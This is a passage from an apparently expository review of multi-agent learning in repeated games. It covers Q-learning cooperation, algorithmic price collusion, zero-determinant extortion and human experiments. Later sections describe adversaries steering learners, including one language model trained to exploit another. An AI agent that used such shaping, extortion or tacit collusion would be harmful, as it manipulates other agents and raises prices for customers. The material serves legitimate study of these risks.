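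Banchio and Mantegazza analysed a continuous-time approximation of this process in which both agents start with the same values. The agents always end in defection if the exploration rate is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). This threshold is 0.67 at g = 1.8, 0.18 at g = 1.2 and just under 0.10 at g = 1.1. Below the threshold, some starting values lead to the cooperative cycle. At g = 1.8 and an exploration rate of 0.1, their formula implies that the agents prefer cooperation about 99% of the time.

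This cooperation depends on an estimation error. While the agents are defecting, each one overestimates the value of cooperating because it has stopped testing that move. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the cycles disappear if the agent updates both values at the same speed, for example by also calculating what the other move would have earned. Agents with this extra information learn to defect. For Q-learners with memory, accurate values can support cooperation, because defecting lowers later rewards.

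In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) is less optimistic about memoryless agents, because they can also fall into long periods of defection, which Compte calls Q-traps. An agent that cooperates while the other defects earns the sucker's payoff, so the two escape only if both happen to try cooperating at about the same time. Random variation in payoffs makes escape harder, particularly when it affects each player separately. In Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation, agents that start in such a trap never leave it.

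Compte then let each player add a fixed bonus to its value of cooperating and choose the size of the bonus for its own benefit. In some settings both players chose a positive bonus, because shorter periods of defection made up for the occasional loss from cooperating too readily. But a player whose opponent always cooperates does better with no bonus.

All these agents keep exploring. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studied memoryless agents that gradually stop exploring. They settle on either cooperation or defection, and a formula involving the learning rate and the rewards determines which. According to Dolgopolov's 2021 working paper of the same title, the result also holds when the two players have different learning rates, and for many ways of exploring.

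A high cooperation rate doesn't show which kind of cooperation two agents have learned. An experimenter can find out by forcing one of them to defect once. A win-stay, lose-shift partner defects in the next round and then cooperates again. A memoryless partner slightly lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating and usually keeps cooperating.

### Why economists call it collusion

Two competing sellers face a similar dilemma, where keeping the price high corresponds to cooperating and undercutting the other seller to defecting. Bertrand and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning researchers usually regard cooperation between agents as desirable, while economists studying pricing regard it as harmful. The economists also take into account the customers, who pay the higher prices.

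The best-known demonstration is a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three other economists, in which Q-learners in a simulated market set prices after seeing those from the previous round. Without being programmed to collude, they learned to keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Grondin and colleagues point out that with two sellers and 15 possible prices, each agent had to learn 3,375 values, compared with eight in the prisoner's dilemma.

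Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Bertrand and colleagues describe a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Machine learning pricing tools spread among the stations after 2017, but profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted them. Grondin and colleagues object that such studies can't distinguish collusion from better pricing, because stations may have improved their pricing models at the same time. The objection is fair, but better pricing alone should also have raised margins at stations whose rivals had not adopted the tools, so the pattern still points toward collusion.

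Grondin and colleagues also question the usual practice of giving every simulated seller the same learning rate and exploration schedule. When these settings differed between sellers, the agents seldom all earned more than they would under competition. Sellers could avoid this mismatch by agreeing on settings or by using the same trained program from one supplier, which would resemble Bertrand and colleagues' shared table. The US Federal Trade Commission has argued that existing competition law covers both practices. But Grondin and colleagues found that somewhat more complex agents, which also learned to model their competitors, could reach high prices without identical settings.

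A seller that doesn't use an algorithm can also break collusion. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market of N sellers in which the lowest price wins every customer. The pricing agents begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game, where prices may be high. One seller then switches to a simple "no-regret" rule, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of the highest possible price, or about 33% for ten sellers.

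The result is less reassuring in small markets, since high prices can persist after such a switch when there are only two sellers. They can also persist in larger markets if the agents adapt to whoever has switched. The model is theoretical, and its human sellers follow a rule that real sellers may not. In laboratory experiments that Collina and colleagues review, prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, but in one study a mixed market had lower prices than an all-human one.

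If regulators identify collusion by its punishments, they could catch agents like Calvano and colleagues' but miss memoryless ones. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the cycles described above can keep prices high in a simple market without any punishment. They also showed that a marketplace could prevent this by telling each seller's algorithm enough about what it would have earned at other prices. The same information would not necessarily stop agents with memory, because high prices can be an equilibrium for them even when all their estimates are correct.

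## How one fixed strategy can control what an adapting opponent earns

When one player keeps a fixed strategy, a competent learner will move toward its best reply to that strategy. The fixed player can therefore choose a strategy based on the reply it will lead the learner to make. Press and Dyson found that a fixed player has far more control than game theorists had thought possible. By remembering only the previous round, it can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Some of these relations give the fixed player most of the gains from cooperation.

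### Counting switches

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, and their strategies are called "zero-determinant" because they work by making a determinant zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary proof, which amounts to counting how often the player changes its move.

A player can't switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between. Over any stretch of play, the numbers of switches in the two directions therefore differ by at most one, and in the long run they balance. The player switches to defection with probability 1 − p₁ after CC and 1 − p₂ after CD. It switches to cooperation with probability p₃ after DC and p₄ after DD. If v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) are the long-run shares of the four outcomes, then

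(p₁ − 1)v(CC) + (p₂ − 1)v(CD) + p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD) = 0.

The opponent can change the four shares, but it can't make this equation false.

Now suppose the player chooses its probabilities so that, for some constants α, β and γ,

- p₁ − 1 = αR + βR + γ
- p₂ − 1 = αS + βT + γ
- p₃ = αT + βS + γ
- p₄ = αP + βP + γ

In each line, α multiplies the player's own reward for that outcome and β multiplies the opponent's. Let U be the player's long-run average payoff and W the opponent's. When we put the four lines into the balance equation, the α terms add up to αU, the β terms to βW and the γ terms to γ, because the shares add up to 1. The result is

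αU + βW + γ = 0.

The opponent can still change where on this line the two payoffs fall, but it can't move them off the line. Having a longer memory or changing strategy on every move doesn't help, since the argument holds however the opponent plays. In a game of N rounds, the expected value of the left-hand side is within 1/N of zero, so the player's control is approximate in short games and becomes more exact in longer ones.

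Few strategies have this property. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suitable constants exist only if 3(1 − p₁) − 2(1 − p₂) + 2p₃ − p₄ = 0. Tit-for-tat satisfies this equation, but always defect and win-stay, lose-shift do not. The probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1, which rules out many relations. For instance, a player can't fix its own payoff, because the only candidate is a strategy that repeats its first move forever.

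### Equalising, extortion and generosity

The table shows four zero-determinant strategies for rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last two columns give the player's average payoff and then the opponent's.

| Strategy | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Relation | Opponent always defects | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equaliser | 3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | W = 2 | 0.75 and 2 | 3.67 and 2 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 | U − 1 = 3(W − 1) | 1 and 1 | 3.73 and 1.91 |
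| Generosity, factor 3 | 1, 2/11, 1, 4/11 | 3 − U = 3(3 − W) | 0.69 and 2.23 | 3 and 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | U = W | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

An equaliser sets α to zero, which removes its own payoff from the relation and fixes the opponent's at −γ/β, a value it can set anywhere from 1 to 3. A learner facing an equaliser cannot improve its payoff, because every strategy earns it the same. In the donation game, generous tit-for-tat with a reciprocity of exactly c/b is an equaliser. Press and Dyson point out that a player could also raise or lower the fixed value over time to reward any behaviour it chooses, which makes it an adversary that changes its play as the opponent learns.

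An extortioner earns more than the mutual defection payoff of 1 by a multiple of the amount its opponent earns above 1. A generous player falls short of the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 by a multiple of its opponent's shortfall. Both strategies give the opponent a reason to cooperate, but an extortioner never earns less than its opponent, while a generous player never earns more. Tit-for-tat is the case where the multiple is 1.

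### Extortion by a factor of three

The extortion strategy in the table is built from the player's surplus minus three times the opponent's, where each surplus is a reward minus 1.

| Outcome | Player's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Player's minus three times opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the last column by a scale φ gives p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄. The strategy is therefore (1 − 4φ, 1 − 13φ, 7φ, 0), and φ can be at most 1/13. Press and Dyson take the midpoint, φ = 1/26, which gives (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The scale determines how readily the player changes its move but does not affect the relation.

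If the opponent always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. The extortioner leaves CC with probability 4/26 and returns to it with probability 7/26, so it spends 7/11 of the rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. It earns an average of (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, per round, and the opponent earns 7 × 3/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91.

No reply earns the opponent more than always cooperating. The sum 3U + 2W is 15 in a round of CC or DC, 10 in CD and 5 in DD, so its average can't exceed 15. Substituting the enforced relation, U = 3W − 2, gives 11W − 6 ≤ 15, so W is at most 21/11. Only an opponent that cooperates in practically every round reaches this limit. An opponent that chooses each move by coin toss earns 1.52, and one that plays win-stay, lose-shift earns 1.45. Tit-for-tat earns only 1, because it makes the two players' payoffs equal, and U = W satisfies the enforced relation only when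 both are 1.

A learner that starts by always defecting can learn to cooperate in small steps. If it cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 1 point in that round. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26, and after being exploited it cooperates again half the time. The learner therefore earns 5 instead of 1 in an average of 7/13 rounds, a gain of about 2.15 points. Press and Dyson tested the rest of the path numerically with an extortion factor of 5. Their learner climbed its payoff gradient under ten different assumptions about how easily it could change each probability, and every time it ended up earning 1.59 while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, but many more trials ended the same way.

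Raising the extortion factor brings diminishing returns, with the extortioner's best payoff approaching 13/3, or about 4.33. The learner's payoff approaches 1, at which point the learner no longer has a reason to cooperate.

According to Press and Dyson, the victim's one way to resist extortion is to refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, if it believes the extortioner might change its strategy. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner's strategy really is fixed, and a naive learner would never consider refusing.

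### Extortion in populations

The extortioner also has to keep to its strategy once its opponent cooperates unconditionally, even though it could then earn 5 a round by always defecting. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund note that an extortioner that switches to always defecting loses what it has gained, because the opponent then has no reason to go on cooperating.

A second difficulty is that when successful strategies spread, extortioners meet each other more often, and two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations whose members tended to copy players with higher payoffs and occasionally tried a random memory-one strategy. Extortion did well only in very small populations, up to about ten players at their settings, where outscoring a rival matters more than scoring well. In larger populations, it mainly helped others to cooperate. Extortioners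 earn the same as unconditional defectors when they play each other, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extortioners. Adami and Hintze likewise conclude, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), that extortioners evolve into less coercive players.

Extortion does much better when the two sides belong to separate populations that adapt at different speeds. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually learned to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side therefore benefited at the faster side's expense, whereas slow learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's population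 helped everyone. The relevant difference is that extortioners in separate populations never play others from their own side.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies prevail within a single population. When they started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies and allowed only zero-determinant strategies to appear, the populations evolved toward generosity. When they then allowed every memory-one strategy, populations spent more than 100 times as long near a certain set of generous strategies as expected by chance, over ten million successful mutations.

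That set excludes the most generous players. A defector that enters a generous population does worse than the residents at first, because it earns less than 3 against them while they earn 3 from each other. But if defectors become common, the residents meet them often and lose more in each encounter than the defectors do. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, when payoffs only weakly affect who copies whom, a generous strategy resists every possible invader if its factor is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) in a population of N. This limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 in large populations. The generous strategy in the table has a factor of 3, which is above the limit for any population size.

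Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund disagree somewhat with Stewart and Plotkin about win-stay, lose-shift. It was the main winner in the first group's simulations, but Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that can replace it and found that generous players sometimes outperform it, particularly when mutations are frequent. Which strategy does best depends on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

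### How people respond to extortion

These results concern players who copy or learn whatever earns them more, but people sometimes refuse an unfair share even when accepting it would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, without telling them what their opponent was. The strong programs used a factor of 3 and the mild ones a factor of 1.5. Each point was worth 10 euro cents.

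| Program | Program's average payoff | Payoff if the person always cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Mild extortion | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 2.35 | 3 |
| Strong generosity | 2.37 | 3 |

The extortion programs outscored the people they played but earned less than the generous programs, because people cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortion, compared with 67.7% against generosity. The gap widened with experience. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10% less lowered a person's earnings by about 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents.

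Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski doubt that the students simply had too little time to discover that cooperating earned them more. They note that people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation about as well. More than half of the participants also said afterward that a wish for equality had influenced their decisions.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether participants knew that they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game was long and people knew about the computer. It then averaged 2.94 points a round, against 2.26 for generosity, and half of the extortion programs earned more than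 the 3 points a round that each player gets from mutual cooperation. People cooperated at about the same rate with both programs, 68% with extortion and 65% with generosity. When they did not know about the computer, generosity's lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60.

More time therefore weakened people's resistance only when they also knew that their opponent was a machine, from which they may not have expected fairness. This makes the human results a poor guide to what a reward-maximising agent would do. A program trained only on its own payoff has no reason to resist an unequal split, and the calculation above implies that it should give in. Models of selfish learning may also be a poor guide to people. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind and casts doubt on whether such learning can fully explain how people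 adapt.

People also attempt extortion, and their success depends on the alternatives each side has. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, they destroyed cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* studied a game where partners could be replaced and some players had more power. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Players can't threaten to find another partner in the standard two-player game, but businesses that deploy AI agents will often be able to.

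### Making extortion unprofitable

The victim of extortion can also be the player whose strategy stays fixed. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for strategies against which an extortioner earns less whenever it raises its extortion factor. They call these strategies unbending. An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more against an unbending strategy will keep reducing it toward 1, where both players receive equal payoffs.

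Consider an extortioner with factor χ facing a generous player with factor g. The extortioner enforces U − P = χ(W − P), and the generous player enforces W − R = g(U − R). The payoffs must satisfy both relations, which gives

U = [P(χ − 1) + Rχ(g − 1)] / (χg − 1).

This falls as χ rises. The next table shows what an extortioner earns against this generous player (with g = 3) and three other fixed strategies, using rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column is for the memory-one strategy that Harper and colleagues trained for tournaments.

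| Extortion factor | Always cooperate | Win-stay, lose-shift | Generosity, factor 3 | Harper and colleagues' strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.36 | 2.50 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.56 | 2.38 | 1.84 |

A greedier extortioner earns more against the first two strategies but less against the last two. Resistance to extortion seems to be a by-product of Harper and colleagues' training. Chen and Fu show that every zero-determinant strategy with a factor above 1 is unbending if its baseline (the payoff at which both players earn the same) is higher than P. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only when T + S is less than 2P. In such games it even outscores the extortioner, but none of the standard reward tables meets this condition.

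By holding out against an extortion factor of 3, the generous player earns 1.50 a round, 0.41 less than the 1.91 it would earn by cooperating unconditionally. The extortioner loses 1.23 a round. Holding out is worthwhile only if the extortioner responds by becoming fairer, which an extortioner that never adapts won't do. Press and Dyson assumed that the victim learns and the extortioner doesn't, and Chen and Fu assumed the opposite, so the two results don't conflict. Both show that a fixed player can determine which behavior earns a learning opponent the most.

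Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt, at various relative speeds. Unbending players could still bring about fairness and cooperation, as long as they stayed partly unbending while they learned. That may be hard if the extortioner has other reasons to persist. *Outlearning extortioners* describes experiments in which extortionate players received a bonus for outscoring their partners, and the partners sometimes gave up trying to discipline them. One study of such bonuses, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, reports the finding stated in its title.

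### Which fixed strategies teach a learner to cooperate

A player who wants cooperation rather than a larger share can use the same kind of control. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2024, published in 2025), McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues simulated a selfish learner against several fixed strategies, with rewards of T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −2. Against most of them, the learner ended up always defecting, earning a high payoff while its opponent earned a low one.

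The learner came to cooperate fully against both tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Against tit-for-tat it learned quickly, and both players' payoffs rose together. Against win-stay, lose-shift it could take much longer, and the fixed player's payoff sometimes fell along the way, because a change that raises the learner's payoff doesn't necessarily raise its opponent's. This matters if nobody knows when the learning will stop, since it could stop while the fixed player's payoff is reduced.

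The rewards in this comparison favour win-stay, lose-shift. Always defecting against it earns an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting and cooperating earn the same, so a learner that maximises its long-run average has no reason to prefer cooperation against win-stay, lose-shift, but still has one against tit-for-tat.

### Learning to equalise payoffs

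Tit-for-tat works as a teacher because it keeps the two payoffs equal, so a learner can raise its own only by raising both. In a game with more moves or changing circumstances, the equivalent of tit-for-tat may not be obvious. McAvoy and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds one by trial and error. They call an agent that uses it an enforcer.

The algorithm relies on a version of the switch-counting argument for discounted games whose state can change. The agent gives a number, f, to each combination of the current state and its own move. It looks for a strategy and a set of numbers such that, in every state and for every pair of moves,

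own reward − opponent's reward = f(now) − δf(next) − (1 − δ)f(first),

where f(next) and f(first) are expected values for the next round and the opening round. If we multiply each round's equation by δᵗ and add them up, each f(next) cancels the f(now) of the following round. Only f(first) remains, and the last term removes it. The discounted payoffs must therefore be equal, whatever the opponent does. The agent never has to estimate long-run payoffs, because the condition involves only two consecutive rounds and the opening one.

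In practice, one neural network represents the strategy and another represents f. After each round, the algorithm adjusts both to shrink the gap between the two sides of the equation. The two sides can't be exactly equal in the discounted prisoner's dilemma, because the agent would have to defect in the first round to match an unconditional defector and cooperate in that round to match an unconditional cooperator. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, the first round carries little weight.

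McAvoy and colleagues trained an enforcer on rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against 100 random memory-one opponents that weren't learning, playing each in turn for about 100 rounds. At the start, an opponent could profit by exploiting the enforcer. By the end, the payoffs that opponents could reach had narrowed almost to a line from 1 for each player to 3 for each player, and the enforcer's behaviour resembled tit-for-tat. An agent can also limit its opponents' options, though less drastically, by responding gradually. McAvoy and Nowak proved that every memory-one strategy has a counterpart that shifts its chance of cooperating step by step, and that any payoffs opponents can reach against the counterpart can also be reached against the original.

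The enforcer also succeeded in a game with two alternating states. One player is red and the other blue, and the coin on offer changes colour every round. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. The two players have very different options in each round, but their positions are equivalent over time, and the enforcer learned to keep their payoffs roughly equal.

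A third game had three moves: defection, mild cooperation and full cooperation. Mild cooperation by both players gave the best payoff, and the trained enforcer gave a selfish opponent a reason to choose mild cooperation. The researchers then gave the algorithm a generous relation as its target, although no strategy in this game can enforce it. The resulting strategy still led a selfish opponent to mild cooperation, so the method can be useful even when its target can't be enforced.

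The hardest test paired the enforcer with an opponent that was learning at the same time, by following the gradient of its own payoff. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by several rounds in which neither player's moves earned a reward. An agent that remembers only one round can still carry information across this gap by using its moves in the empty rounds to record what happened. Over 100 runs, both players' average payoffs rose. In some runs the pair quickly reached mutual cooperation, while in others they made little progress. In an unsuccessful run that McAvoy and colleagues examined, the enforcer had already made cooperation the opponent's best choice, but the opponent's learning rule had not found it.

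An enforcer depends on its opponent in this way because it does not maximize its own payoff. It only keeps the two payoffs equal, so the opponent has to raise them. The method also requires the agent to observe the other player's rewards, which would often be private outside a simulation. Equal payoffs are a sensible standard of fairness only when the two players' positions are interchangeable, and the algorithm is not restricted to fair outcomes. The constants α, β and γ set its target, so a developer could use it to train an extortioner in any game that allows one.

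## How an adversary steers an agent whose learning rule it knows

An extortioner keeps one strategy and waits for the learner to respond to it. An adversary that knows how the learner updates can do more, because it can calculate how each of its moves will change what the learner does next. It can therefore treat manipulation as an ordinary planning problem, with the learner's internal estimates as the state and the adversary's moves as the controls.

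### Planning against a Q-learner

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, solved this problem for a Q-learner that does not remember earlier rounds. The learner stores one value for cooperating, Q(C), and one for defecting, Q(D). After each round, it moves the value of the move it just made 5% of the way toward the reward it received and leaves the other value alone. It cooperates with probability

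1 / (1 + e^((Q(D) − Q(C))/τ)).

Arslantas and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so the learner rarely experiments. If one move's value is 0.05 higher than the other's, the learner makes that move 99.3% of the time.

The adversary knows this rule, the rewards and the starting values (both zero), and it sees every move, so it can redo the learner's arithmetic after each round and know both values exactly. The two values determine the learner's chance of cooperating, and the next pair of moves determines how the values change, so the adversary can ignore the rest of the history. Arslantas and colleagues divided the range of each value into 100 intervals, then used dynamic programming, a standard planning method that works backward from later rewards, to find the adversary's best move in each of the 10,000 cells. They proved that the error from this rounding shrinks as the grid gets finer, but their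 bound on it is too loose to be very useful at these settings, so the evidence that the method works comes from simulation.

In 100 trials, two Q-learners playing each other cooperated about 95% of the time. When the adversary replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the adversary got the learner to cooperate in rounds when the adversary defected. The adversary's normalised payoff was 0.2051, compared with 0.1041 for the Q-learner it replaced. Arslantas and colleagues don't list the rewards of their dilemma, so these payoffs can be compared only with each other. The discount factor was 0.8, which puts about 99% of the weight on the first 20 rounds, so the payoff mostly reflects how quickly the adversary gained control.

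They see this as a warning to businesses that adopt Q-learners in the hope of tacit collusion, since a competitor with a more sophisticated program could exploit them.

### How occasional cooperation keeps the victim cooperating

The learner is vulnerable because its estimate of the value of defecting stays the same while it cooperates, so it never learns that defecting would earn more.

Suppose the rewards are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the learner values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 1.3. The value of cooperating falls by 5% each time the adversary defects and moves 5% of the way up to 3 each time it cooperates. If the adversary cooperates only when this value has dropped below 1.15, the value stays between about 1.09 and 1.25, so the learner keeps cooperating. The adversary cooperates in only about 39% of rounds and averages about 4.2 a round, while the learner averages about 1.2.

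The learner's chance of defecting in any of these rounds is less than one in 10,000. If it defects while the adversary is cooperating, it earns 5, and its value of defecting rises from 1 to 1.2. The adversary can correct this by defecting for about ten rounds, until that value has fallen far enough for the learner to try cooperating again.

The timing of the adversary's cooperation matters as much as the amount. If the adversary cooperated in a random 39% of rounds, the learner's value of cooperating would sometimes fall below 1 by chance. The learner would then defect, earn about 2.6 a round, and have no reason to return to cooperating. An adversary that plans ahead avoids this by cooperating just before the value falls below 1. With a smaller safety margin, it could cooperate in little more than a third of rounds and earn close to 4.33 a round, which is also the limit for extortion with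 these rewards.

A Q-learner that remembers the last round has eight values instead of two. An equally fine grid would have 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ cells, so an adversary would have to use a cruder approximation or learn its plan by practice. The experiments below test learners with one round of memory, but they follow payoff gradients instead of using Q-learning.

### What an adversary can earn against a no-regret learner

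The exploited Q-learner would have earned more by always defecting. Game theorists measure this shortfall as regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. A no-regret learner has an average regret per round that shrinks toward zero, whatever the opponent does.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) compared what an adversary can earn against a no-regret learner with the game's Stackelberg value, which is what a player would earn by committing to a strategy first if the opponent saw the commitment and chose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, the adversary can always secure at least roughly this value, and it cannot get more if the learner has only two actions.

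In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to any commitment is to defect, so a player who commits first can expect at most 1 point. An adversary therefore can't exploit a memoryless no-regret learner in this game. Cooperating earns the learner at least 1 point less than defecting in any round, so a learner that kept cooperating in 10% of rounds would have an average regret of at least 0.1. An adversary can exploit Arslantas and colleagues' learner because its rule lacks the no-regret property. However, two memoryless no-regret learners end up defecting against each other, which earns each of them 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

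Suppose instead that each of the learner's actions is a whole memory-one strategy, which it uses for many rounds before choosing again. The adversary can then commit to extortion, to which the best reply is cooperation, so committing first is worth almost 4.33. The learner also now has more than two actions, and Deng and colleagues show that this can let the adversary earn even more than the Stackelberg value against mean-based learners, which favour whichever action has the best average record so far. That average changes slowly, so the adversary can make an action look good and then exploit the learner until the average catches up.

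Some learners have a stronger property called no swap regret, which means they could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with some other action. Deng and colleagues proved that an adversary can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner.

An adversary that doesn't know its best commitment in advance can work it out by playing against the learner, but this may take a very long time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example of a game in which the time needed grows polynomially with the number of actions if the learner has no swap regret, but exponentially if it is mean-based, even though mean-based learners are generally more exploitable.

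### Learning to manipulate by practice

An adversary that has no description of the victim's learning rule can still learn to manipulate the victim by practising on a copy of it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called M-FOS, which treats an entire repeated game as one step of a larger game. At each step, a neural network takes both players' current memory-one strategies as input and outputs the strategy its own side will use next. The two strategies then play each other, the victim updates its strategy, and the next step begins. After 100 steps, both sides start again from random strategies. Standard trial-and-error methods adjust the network to raise its total payoff over all 100 steps, so it can learn to accept a loss now in order to gain more from the victim's later play.

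Lu and colleagues used LOLA's reward table, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The opponents included naive gradient learners and LOLA agents, which account for the opponent's next learning step.

| Opponent | M-FOS's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA, M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 |
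| LOLA, M-FOS trained with a policy gradient method | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

With these rewards, no fixed strategy could average more than −0.5 in the long run against a learner that always found its best reply. M-FOS nearly reached this figure against the naive learner, even though its average includes the early rounds, when the learner was not yet cooperating. The naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that M-FOS played something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably, then switched back and forth between extortion and outright defection faster than the learner could adjust.

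To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and take a thousand gradient steps toward the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under extortion. Lu and colleagues had not programmed M-FOS to extort, and they believe it was the first learning algorithm to discover the strategy.

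The evidence that M-FOS can exploit LOLA is weaker. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each opponent. Only the version trained with a genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, while the other cooperated with it.

Two M-FOS agents reached mutual cooperation, with strategies close to tit-for-tat, but they needed a special training schedule. Each agent first trained only against naive learners, then faced another M-FOS agent more and more often until that was its only opponent. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because training agents only against each other is unstable, and the outcome depends heavily on their starting point.

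### A test with less information

M-FOS receives the victim's exact probabilities in these experiments, which a real adversary usually wouldn't have. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage. Its agent, DUOS, plays matches of 20 rounds and changes its memory-one strategy after each match. A trained network computes each change from only DUOS's own strategy and rewards and the moves it has observed. The naive learner it faced had more information, because it received DUOS's exact strategy before every update.

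With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS averaged 3.96 a round over 50 matches, while the naive learner averaged 0.90. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final strategy unchanged from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore first led the learner to cooperate, then moved to a strategy that would not have produced that cooperation on its own.

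Lee and colleagues also retrained M-FOS and several other methods for the same tournament. M-FOS averaged 3.88 against the naive learner, which averaged 1.08. Shaper, which like DUOS has no access to the opponent's strategy, earned 3.53 while the learner earned 1.57. Naive memory-one learners are therefore vulnerable under more than one reward table and to more than one kind of adversary.

### One language model shaping another

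*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could steer another. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. In every round, each model received a description of the game and the last outcome, and answered with a single letter for its move. The rewards were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

When both models trained as naive learners, they ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. The researchers then turned one of them into a shaper by giving it a running count of how often each outcome had occurred and updating its weights only after five games of 20 rounds, using the total reward from all five. The other model updated after every game, so the shaper's total reflected how its play had changed what the other model learned.

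After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 a round and its victim 0.10. The best fixed strategy could earn only 3.67 against a victim that always found its best reply. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it steady for a while to keep the victim cooperating, and then slowly reduced it almost to nothing. When Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the victim's initial cooperation from about 25% to 75%, the shaper always ended above 3.9 a round. It spent longer encouraging the victims that cooperated least at first. The running count alone did not explain the result, because a naive learner that received a count of the outcomes within each game still ended in mutual defection.

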